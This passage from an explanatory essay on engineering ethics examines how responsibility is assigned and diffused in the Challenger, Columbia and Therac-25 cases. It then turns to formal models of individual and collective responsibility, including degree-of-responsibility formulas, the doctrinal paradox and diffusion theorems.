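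NASA already had the numbers it asked for in its records. The participants had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, and found no pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found heat damage in the joints between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. Vaughan attributes the omission to what engineers already believed about cold from earlier flights. Other authors think it shows that nobody had taught the engineers to analyse trends properly. On either explanation, a better graph would have helped Boisjoly more than extra courage.

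### Ethics before the crisis

Like Basart and Serra, Lynch and Kline admire heroes such as Boisjoly but object to building engineering ethics around them. Textbooks tend to assume that somebody is knowingly trading safety for money, which Vaughan calls "amoral calculation", and that the engineer must find the strength to resist. But students rarely want to imitate tragic figures, and stories about heroes teach them to admire resistance whether or not it succeeds. Lynch and Kline also doubt that giving engineers a veto would solve the problem, because on Mark's account a veto might have stopped every launch.

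They want ethics to begin while a problem is still small enough to correct without heroism. Engineers should notice when a decision is becoming a precedent, and remember that others may read more into it than they intended. They should look for gradual changes in what they accept and find ways to reverse them. They should also be careful with numbers. People tend to dismiss sound judgement that lacks quantitative proof, but they can also wrongly believe they understand something because they have calculated it, as happened at Thiokol with the limit of 0.090 inches.

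Lynch and Kline propose changes to both the invented and the historical cases used in classrooms. In one exercise, an engineer named Jay has a boss who is sure that catalyst A is better than catalyst B, although tests by inexperienced assistants favour B. The boss orders Jay to write a report by working backwards from the preferred answer. Students can choose to write the report, refuse, protest or complain to a more senior manager, but most choose "other" and suggest something practical, such as running the tests again. Lynch and Kline consider this a serious attempt to solve the dilemma, though a teacher of moral theory may think the students are dodging it. They would give students more to work with, including the laboratory's routines, past decisions and personalities. Students would write a persuasive case for their plan, then take turns playing Jay and his boss, who may be under pressure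 that Jay does not see.

Lynch and Kline's historical example is the DC-10 airliner that crashed after leaving Paris in 1974, when a cargo door blew out, killing all 346 people on board. Teachers usually concentrate on Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, who wrote a memo in 1972 calling for a redesign, which his superiors rejected. Lynch and Kline would have students examine the contract, which made Convair responsible for design changes made after it had accepted the original design. Engineers often help negotiate such contracts, and could see in advance how the terms might limit what they can do later. Students would also learn that manufacturers employed most of the inspectors who acted for the US aviation regulator. Finally, they would study the problems that can arise when a product moves to another country. The instructions for closing the door were in English,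 and the baggage handler who closed it was fluent in several other languages but not in English.

Lynch and Kline report no trial of whether graduates who had done these exercises would notice more at work.

### Excusing the engineers

Roger Boisjoly judged the decision much more harshly than Vaughan did. In *Ethical Decisions*, he described the private discussion at Thiokol as an "unethical decision-making forum", and elsewhere he called the launch decision irresponsible. He had told the Commission in 1986 that managers were entitled to decide after hearing from their engineers, so he seems to have objected to how these managers did it. Russell Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican (1989) take a less personal approach in *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*. They follow the engineer's attempts to stop the launch and then to set the record straight, but identify the underlying problem as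 the ambiguous relationship between individual and organisational responsibility.

Vaughan argued that Boisjoly, too, had considered the joint an acceptable risk until the eve of the launch, because he trusted the backup ring. This is hard to accept without qualification, given his own memos. In July 1985 he warned Lund that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He testified that he had been comfortable with flights in normal conditions, so he may have believed that the shuttle could keep flying in warm weather even though the joint needed urgent repair.

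Some of his colleagues had doubts as well. Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the motors, thought Thiokol should stop shipping them until it had fixed the seals. He said so to others on the team working on the problem but, he admitted, "not to the right people". In December 1985 Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, asked for the O-ring problem to be officially closed although it remained unsolved. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." By then the group accepted the risk partly because people who no longer believed it was acceptable did as they were told.

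Readers can easily miss this if they take Vaughan to mean that everybody followed the culture and nobody did anything wrong. Kline found that engineering students who read her tended to excuse the engineers, and he looked for ways to counter that tendency in his teaching. In 2015 Lynch argued for a middle path between moralising about engineers and excusing them. His example was green chemistry, whose founders drew up new rules for making chemicals by studying earlier chemists' missed chances to avoid pollution.

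This approach suits Challenger well, because the missed chances are specific. Ray had recommended a redesign in 1977, four years before the first flight. Anyone with the flight records could have drawn the full temperature graph. Hardy said during the teleconference that he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its original recommendation. Vaughan's research helps explain why Lund did not do so, but he still had the choice.

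### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster. Murata, citing the investigation board's report, writes that managers had come to classify such strikes as an accepted risk and something to repair between flights.

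The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Ride, who served on both inquiries, heard "echoes" of Challenger. After the report came out, a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

Murata draws on the philosopher John Ladd to argue that avoiding such accidents takes "civic virtue", a concern for other people's safety that everyone involved should have, including the politicians who set NASA's budget. He does not think new rules can create this concern, and he warns that they can bring new risks.

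Lynch and Kline had hoped to help engineers notice danger sooner, but noticing was not the main difficulty with Columbia. Engineers saw the foam strike on film soon after the shuttle reached orbit, and tried three times to get pictures of the wing. The requests did not go through formal channels, and a senior manager turned them down. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe without the pictures that might have shown it. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave danger and quoting a NASA motto about speaking up if something was not safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

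## How dividing work among many people leaves no one answerable

Columbia's engineers feared that the wing was damaged but had no authority to order pictures of it, and the managers who could order them were not worried. Large organisations often separate knowledge from power in this way. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called the consequence the problem of many hands. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extends the idea to organisations of every kind. So many people contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is responsible for the results.

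### An unknown culprit or no culprit

Dividing work among many people can leave no one answerable in two ways. Sometimes somebody deserves the blame, but outsiders cannot discover who because the records are poor or colleagues protect each other. A thorough investigation would identify that person. In other cases, everyone knows who did what, but no one person's conduct meets the conditions for blame, and an investigation would only confirm this.

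Only the second fits the definition in a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart. The definition, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that it is reasonable to hold the collective responsible but not any of its members.

An invented case in TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *The Problem of Many Hands* shows how easily the two situations are confused. A researcher studies the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material. The director of a fire brigade hires a designer, who uses the material for the firefighters' uniforms. It turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and the man who cleans the uniforms dies. The course says that with so many people involved, it is impossible to identify the one who is responsible, even though it is clear who did what.

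The case meets van de Poel's definition of the problem of many hands only if the group could reasonably have discovered the reaction with washing powder, perhaps by washing a sample before ordering the uniforms, and nobody had the job of checking. If nobody could have foreseen the reaction, the death was an accident, and the group is no more to blame than its members are.

Van de Poel and his colleagues do not regard every such gap as a moral problem. Whether it is one depends on why people want to assign responsibility, and in which sense of the word. Their book describes a version of the problem for each of five senses, including blameworthiness, liability and obligation. If the brigade's insurer pays the cleaner's family, there is no gap in compensation, even though nobody was at fault. But to prevent another death, somebody needs a forward-looking duty to test new materials. Anyone who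 wants to punish a culprit will find a gap, but could fill it only by punishing someone who does not deserve it.

### Three excuses

Division of labour makes three of the four usual conditions for blame harder to establish, because it gives people excuses that someone working alone could seldom use. It does not affect the fourth condition, competence.

Under the ordinary test of causation, a person caused an outcome if it would not have happened without their action. Suppose two engineers approve a cracked part that needs only one approval to ship. Each can truthfully say that the part would have shipped anyway. Thompson points out that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody caused the shipment. He therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient action. Each engineer's approval would have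 been necessary without the other's, so both contributed. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to claim shortfalls in individual responsibility, and trace the mistake mainly to those philosophers' methods.

Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to identify who is responsible. Hardly anyone could have caused all the environmental damage from the Gulf oil spill, but investigators have a better chance of naming the people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

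Thompson accepts ignorance, the second excuse, only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen what a particular subordinate would do, if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish quickly. This weakens the project manager's plea of ignorance in the office-block fire, since anyone who gives one person four sites to finish in a week should expect her to skip something.

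Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their choices. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who has to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is responsible for what he does in the storm, even though he did not choose it. Perhaps US regulators had to let companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted that the companies spend more on safety.

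Thompson expects investigators who look past these excuses to find many more responsible individuals than they usually do. He still thinks some responsibility is left unassigned, because even the combined faults of these people seem small compared with the disaster. To address this, he proposes giving a named body the duty to correct the organisation's structure. But the difference in size between the faults and the disaster is weak evidence that any responsibility is left over. A driver who looks away for a second can kill a family, and we do not conclude from the size of the harm that other people must share the blame.

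### Engineers at Twente

Thompson argues from disasters, while Tsjalling Swierstra and Jaap Jelsma, in a chapter of Harbers (2005), *Inside the Politics of Technology*, looked at ordinary research at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They suspect that writers on engineering ethics are fond of whistleblowing because it comes close to meeting the usual conditions for holding someone responsible. A whistleblower knows about the danger and can avert it by going public, and only pressure from the employer stands in the way. In everyday work, however, an engineer is one contributor with little power, who cannot predict what other people will do with the product. Swierstra and Jelsma call it "moralism" to burden individuals with responsibilities they cannot meet.

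The interviews came from a project the university started after a dispute over a research contract with Urenco, a nearby uranium-enrichment company. The university had earlier declared that it would not do research with military applications, and enriching uranium by laser might have had some. When asked about their social responsibility, the university's engineers gave answers that closely followed the conditions for blame. They said they only supplied instruments and other people decided how to use them. They depended on money from business, which one engineer said "leaves little room for principles". They also found the effects of their work too complicated and slow to foresee. One had watched cheaper medical techniques raise total costs because doctors used them more often.

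Swierstra and Jelsma accept much of this but note some inconsistencies. Engineers who disclaimed responsibility for harmful uses of their work were keen to share responsibility for beneficial ones. They also said they worked with companies only if the research was scientifically relevant. If they could turn down a company for scientific reasons, they could presumably turn one down for moral reasons too.

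One of the university's own projects tested the claim that prediction was impossible. A group of chemists who made materials that dissolve harmlessly in the body wanted to develop a biodegradable plastic for packaging, and assumed that society needed it. After a chemical company declined to support them, they applied to a university fund that required a critical assessment of the project's social implications. The assessment, a year into the research, shocked them. It found that policy writers were comparing biodegradable plastics with recycling and reuse, and that the Dutch national environmental plans did not mention them as a way to reduce waste. The chemists changed their aim to a plastic that cities could compost with household waste, and found a partner at another university to test whether it would break down.

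The researchers did not predict everything their plastic might do, but once their funding depended on it, they learned enough to change the design. Swierstra and Jelsma conclude that engineers have a "second-order" responsibility. Even when engineers cannot meet the conditions for moral responsibility, they can press for funding rules and procedures that would allow them to meet those conditions. The evidence comes from a single project, in which the chemists discovered a lack of demand and could design around it. They did not have to decide whether to abandon profitable work because it was dangerous.

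### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Computing makes it even easier to avoid answering for harm. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that hand important functions over to computers, and she and her co-authors revisited them in a later paper (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022).

- **Many hands.** This is Thompson's problem, applied to the people who build a computer system.
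- **Bugs.** Developers shrug off errors by suggesting that all software has them.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies keep the property rights in their programs but use licence terms to decline responsibility for what the programs do.

Nissenbaum is mainly concerned with accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions her among several authors who want to move attention away from the narrower question of who must pay.

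### Six overdoses

All four barriers bear on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single dose was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and government files.

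| Date and place | What staff saw at the time | Estimated dose (rads) | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | No marks on the skin at first | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | A display reading "no dose" | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Striped reddening of the skin | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer; minor disability after surgery |
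| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | "Malfunction 54" and a very low dose reading | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | "Malfunction 54" | Over 4,000 by the hospital's measurement, 25,000 by AECL's | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | No dose on the display | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. For electrons, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. X-rays required a beam about a hundred times stronger, which struck a target and then passed through a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A third turntable position, used for aiming with an ordinary light, put a mirror in the path, and the beam was supposed to be off. The machine was therefore dangerous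 whenever the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by adapting code from older machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and did not justify the figure.

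The operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-rays, as she did for most patients, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program had already begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for corrections throughout, but because of a coding error it checked only during the first part of that time. This part of the program could therefore miss a correction that a fast typist finished before the magnets were set. Another part detected the change and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam came on with its X-ray settings.

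A different error caused the last accident, at Yakima. While the operator prepared the machine, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, and the beam came on with the mirror still in its path. AECL fixed the error by giving the counter a constant value.

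The Therac-20's program contained the same error as the program at Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found it because fuses on his machine blew whenever a new class of students began practising. Their unusual ways of editing triggered the fault, and the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

### What each party knew

The operators knew the least. A typical error message was the word "malfunction" followed by a number that the operator's manual did not explain. According to an AECL technician, "Malfunction 54" meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. After many kinds of error, the operator could continue by pressing a single key, up to five times. These stoppages were so common, about 40 a day at one clinic, that operators considered them a nuisance. The operator at Tyler had also been taught that an overdose was virtually impossible. In March 1986,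 she pressed the key to continue while her patient was trying to get off the table. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The hospital could have prevented that part of the accident by treating no one until both worked.

The hospitals' physicists knew more, but each knew mainly about his own machine. Days after the first accident, Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Its engineers said it could not. The staff at Yakima suspected the machine so little that they X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, put his machine back into service after the first accident there, when neither AECL nor an independent firm could find a fault. After the second, he shut it down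 and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them to type faster.

AECL was the only party in a position to connect the accidents. After the Hamilton accident, its engineers suspected a faulty switch but could not make it fail. They modified the switch and claimed this made the machine at least a hundred thousand times safer. A patient's lawsuit over the Marietta accident reached the company in November 1985. Yet in February 1986 an AECL supervisor wrote to Yakima that the machine could not have caused the injury there and that there had apparently been no similar ones. A month later, according to Hager, AECL's staff told him they knew of no overdoses.

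AECL also knew that a separate device could verify the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended one in September 1985, and the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau asked for one in November. The Bureau also wanted errors in the dose rate to end the treatment. AECL did not install the device, and only reduced from five to three the number of times an operator could press the key to continue. The Bureau had legal powers over the safety of such machines, but AECL had still not met the Bureau's requirements when the patients at Tyler received their overdoses.

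The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the Therac-25 onto the market after AECL notified it that the machine was substantially equivalent to existing products. Hospitals had no duty to report accidents to the agency until the law changed in 1990. The FDA learned about Tyler from the Texas health department, and in May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. AECL first advised users to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape the switch open. The FDA complained that AECL had not described the defect or its hazards. Clinics continued treating patients while the FDA and AECL exchanged revisions of the plan, and the sixth overdose came eight months after the machine was declared defective. The FDA had AECL recommend an end to routine use only after that overdose. The final plan included a device to show the turntable's position and a hardware circuit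 to shut off the beam independently of the software.

### A gap or several failures?

At the time of the first accident, the case somewhat resembled a true gap. The programmer may have assumed that other people would catch his mistakes in testing, and the safety analysts assumed that testing had already caught them. Whoever decided against the interlocks could rely on years of apparently safe use of older machines. But Leveson and Turner hold that designing a dangerous system in which one failure can cause an accident violates basic engineering principles. The decision about the interlocks was therefore negligent even if nobody at AECL knew of either coding error.

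With each accident it became harder to plead ignorance. The supervisor who wrote to Yakima may not have known about Hamilton, since FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. By Thompson's standard, not knowing is a poor excuse. A person who assures a hospital that there have been no similar injuries ought to check first, and managers who set up no way of checking are also at fault. By the spring of 1986, identifiable organisations had failed in several distinct ways, and most of the failures were AECL's.

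The other barriers in Nissenbaum's list do not excuse the company either. Leveson and Turner agree that there will always be another bug, but they argue for keeping independent hardware backups because nobody can count on finding every error in time. They object that most earlier accounts blamed a software error and stopped there. The lesson had not spread far by 2017, when Leveson reported in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers still had great confidence in software, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups.

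Identifying the individuals responsible is harder. Leveson and Turner could learn nothing about the programmer's background, and none of the AECL employees whom lawyers questioned in one of the suits could describe his education or experience. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete. The lack of evidence about who decided what does not show that everyone at AECL was blameless, and van de Poel's definition requires that no individual could reasonably be held responsible.

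The missing names mattered little for some purposes. The FDA obtained the hardware changes by dealing with AECL as a company, and the patient at Marietta and the family of the last patient at Yakima settled their lawsuits. But settling a claim can make it harder to find out what happened. The lawyers in one case tried to question the programmer, who had left AECL in 1986, but the case settled before they could.

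## Calculating one person's share in a joint decision

Even if the lawyers had questioned everyone at AECL and found out exactly who decided what, they would still have had to work out how much each decision contributed to the overdoses, because several decisions together led to them. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed ways to calculate each person's share of responsibility. They often use votes as examples, because a vote has fixed rules and each person's choice is clear.

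### The degree of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single voter could have changed the result, yet the votes together caused it. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any one of the six supporters could have changed it. An all-or-nothing idea of causation treats these cases alike. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern set out to find a measure that distinguishes them.

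A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice alone decides the outcome. In an election won 11–0, five other people must switch sides to make the vote 6–5, after which one more switch reverses the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and each of the winner's supporters has a degree of 1. The other five voters have a degree of 0 because their votes did not help cause the victory.

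Suppose five reviewers all approve a faulty design. If approval requires only a majority, one reviewer's refusal would have stopped the design only if two others had also refused, so each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If approval requires every signature, any reviewer could have stopped the design alone, so each has a degree of 1.

| Approvals required | Other refusals needed (k) | Each reviewer's degree | Sum of the five degrees |
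|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The degrees need not add up to one. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities, even though they lie between 0 and 1. By this measure, a manager who tells five reviewers that each bears a fifth of the responsibility is right only if one signature would have been enough. Whoever set the number of signatures required also affected every reviewer's degree, without changing what any reviewer did.

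Requiring every signature has the opposite effect on rejections. If all five reviewers refuse to sign a sound design, four would have to change their minds before the fifth refusal decided the outcome, so each reviewer's degree of responsibility for the rejection is only 1/5.

A reviewer's degree of responsibility also depends on how colleagues vote. If the faulty design passes by 3–2 under majority rule, each person who approved it has a degree of 1, compared with 1/3 after a unanimous vote, though they may have been just as careless in both cases. This makes the degree a poor measure of blame, which Davis argues need not shrink when more people share it. It better measures how close a person came to being able to change the outcome alone.

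The same formula applies to faults in a machine. Suppose one engineer's mistake weakens a pump's seal and another's weakens its casing, and either fault is enough to make the pump fail. If both parts give way at the same moment, correcting one fault would save the pump only if the other had also been removed, so each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Thompson's two engineers, who both approved a cracked part that needed only one approval, have the same degree.

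The answer is less clear if one fault does its damage first. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, but Suzy's may be 1 or 1/2. It is 1 if we may imagine Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if we rule that out because his aim is perfect. Someone has to decide which imagined situations are reasonable before calculating the degree.

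Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to assess fault tolerance. If any one of three components can keep a machine running, each has a degree of 1/3, and the machine can survive the loss of two. A component with a degree of 1 has no backup.

Other methods, such as Shapley values, do make the shares add up. Shapley values average each person's contribution over every order in which the people could join. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) describes them as a widely used way of dividing collective rewards or costs. They would give each of the five reviewers one fifth under every rule in the table, which is tidier but hides the effect of the rule.

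*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which concerns groups of people and AI agents, also starts by requiring the shares to add up to the whole. This requirement leads to an impossibility theorem when combined with other conditions, including a link between responsibility and what each member could know. Letting the shares add up to less than the whole weakens the theorem, but leaves part of the responsibility for every type of outcome unassigned.

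### When a group approves what its members reject

So far, each reviewer has voted on a single question. Real reviews usually cover several questions, and the group's answers to them can conflict with its members' conclusions. Suppose three reviewers agree that a valve is fit for release only if the load calculation is correct and the material test was valid.

| | Calculation correct? | Test valid? | Release the valve? |
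|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three reviewers reason consistently, yet a majority accepts each premise and two of the three reject the conclusion. The company will release the valve if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes directly on the release.

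Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise in courts. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) includes a case in which either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would entitle a defendant to a new trial. One judge accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and a third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a new trial, but neither ground has a majority, so a court that votes on each ground separately refuses it.

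With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) describes a court that must find three conditions satisfied before it holds a defendant liable for breaking a contract. Each of the three judges rejects a different condition. Every condition still has a 2–1 majority, so the court finds the defendant liable although no judge thinks he is. List adds that, in general, a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on every one of several connected questions and keep its judgements consistent.

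List and Pettit use such cases to argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with views that are not simply those of its members. An agent in List's sense has goals and beliefs about its surroundings, and acts on them. Even a thermostat meets this definition. To be responsible, a group must also meet much the same conditions of competence, knowledge and freedom as a person, and List thinks a well-organised company can.

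List takes from Pettit the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. List accepts that some disasters are pure accidents, and he does not claim that the company must be responsible simply because people want someone to blame. He thinks individuals can still be responsible for authorising or carrying out a group's decisions, or for designing the organisation.

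Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the axioms List and Pettit rely on describe neither how groups form judgements nor how they should form them. Even if they are right, a company that votes on each premise can still release a valve that most of its reviewers reject. The objection is relevant to whether to hold the company itself responsible.

### Is anyone responsible for the release?

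A responsibility void occurs when several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. This is close to the problem of many hands, except that the group need not be responsible either. Pettit thinks a void can arise when every member opposes the group's conclusion.

Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*. Blame usually requires that a person was free to do otherwise, which they interpret as having had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome. Each judge in List's court had such an alternative, because each could have voted "no" on all three conditions. Chockler and Halpern's formula also leaves no void in this case. Each condition passed by 2–1, so every "yes" vote was decisive, and each judge has a degree of responsibility of 1 for a verdict that all of them thought was wrong.

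In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) confirm that this kind of committee cannot produce a responsibility void if its members may vote against their real opinions. But they prove that some other procedures can.

Voting insincerely is a troubling alternative in an engineering review. The second reviewer could have blocked the valve by recording that the load calculation was wrong when she believed it was right, but this would have misled engineers who later relied on the review. Objecting to the voting procedure or writing a dissent would have been better, but a model that contains only votes leaves out both options.

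Braham and van Hees also prove that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes must allow voids or "fragmentation" unless it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same result. In their example, a hiring committee's chairman breaks a three-way tie in favour of Ben, a social choice theorist. A member who voted for Alice, another social choice theorist, is partly responsible for the choice of field but not for the choice of a man. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids. Engineers should find this easy to accept, since one specialist commonly answers for a structure's strength and another for its software.

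### Naumov and Tao's theorem

Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that removing shared responsibility altogether also requires something like a dictator. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. "Diffusion" means that at least two people are responsible in this sense for the same outcome, whether or not their parts feel small to them.

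The main theorem is that "any diffusion-free mechanism is an elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, every route to a decision passes through a point at which one person can guarantee any possible outcome. That person may differ from route to route. With only two people, a diffusion-free mechanism must be a plain dictatorship, in which one of them has this power from the start.

The proof assumes that people act in turn and know all the earlier choices. The procedure must also be finite, have at least two possible outcomes and involve no chance. These assumptions exclude secret or simultaneous ballots.

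The converse of the theorem is false. If we treat the US Congress as one agent, it is a dictator over legislation, because it can drop any bill or override a president's veto. But when the president vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, either could have made the bill law, so responsibility is still diffused.

Suppose a company needs two engineers to sign a release, one after the other. If both sign, each could have prevented the release, so they share responsibility for it. The company can remove this diffusion of responsibility only by letting one engineer decide alone, which defeats the purpose of the second signature. Naumov and Tao consider diffusion generally undesirable because it lets people blame one another.

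Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat the same feature as a safeguard. They call a procedure "peer k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In their example, six factories discharge waste in turn, each into one of two neighbouring lakes, and four loads in any of the three lakes kill its fish. If one agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three, either can protect all the fish by sending one load to each lake. They prove that whenever reassigning control can achieve k-oversight, k agents are enough. When a design is dangerous, having a second person who can stop it is usually more important than avoiding a later argument about blame.

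This strict test of responsibility has odd results. When five reviewers vote by simultaneous ballot and a majority decides, none of them can guarantee that the design will not pass. Under the test, nobody is therefore responsible for a unanimous approval, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each reviewer a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a more disturbing example. In many US states, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner from execution. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither the board nor the governor is responsible by the paper's calculation, because neither could have guaranteed clemency alone. The board's refusal still made the execution certain. Jiang and Naumov recognise this as another sense of responsibility,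 which their calculation does not cover.

### Knowledge, role and the agenda

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not depend on what people knew, so they add a "degree of blame". This is the average degree of responsibility over the situations a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has live bullets but not which one. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each man thought all ten were equally likely to have them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

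Suppose one of the five design reviewers thought there was a one in ten chance that the design was faulty and was sure that her colleagues would approve it. Under majority rule, her degree of blame for releasing a faulty design is 1/10 × 1/3, or 1/30. But she would have even less blame if she had been carelessly confident in the design. Similarly, AECL's safety analysts would have almost no blame for the computer selecting the wrong energy if we used their own tiny estimate of the chance. Chockler and Halpern allow us to use what a person should have believed instead, but we can't get that belief from the formula.

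People's roles also matter. One of five reviewers may be the only specialist in metal fatigue, and the other four may have approved the design because she did. Counting votes still gives all five the same degree of responsibility. Braham and van Hees state that their model leaves out formal roles and offices, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them.

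Finally, somebody decides what the group votes on. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, points out that the ideal of deliberative democracy does not settle whether a group should vote on the premises or on the conclusion. In the valve case, a chairman who has the group vote on the premises gets the valve released without casting a vote himself. His degree of responsibility is 0 if the calculation includes only the votes, but 1 if it includes his choice of procedure, since a vote on the conclusion would have stopped the release.

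*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), a companion paper by Naumov and Tao, models another yes-or-no decision. A university dean can decide alone or hand the question to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. No committee member is ever individually responsible, but the dean always is, because he could have decided alone. At Thiokol, Mason called for a management decision, which left the engineers without a say. A calculation that began with the managers' choices would miss Mason's part in deciding who got to choose.

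## How software and AI supply chains separate makers from effects

Calculating one person's share in an outcome requires a list of the people involved and the choices open to each. Such a list is easy to make for a committee, but a company that builds a product from other companies' software may not know everyone whose work is in it. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) give the example of a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own. They call this kind of arrangement, in which several parties contribute to an AI product, an algorithmic supply chain.

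### A repairs assistant and its makers

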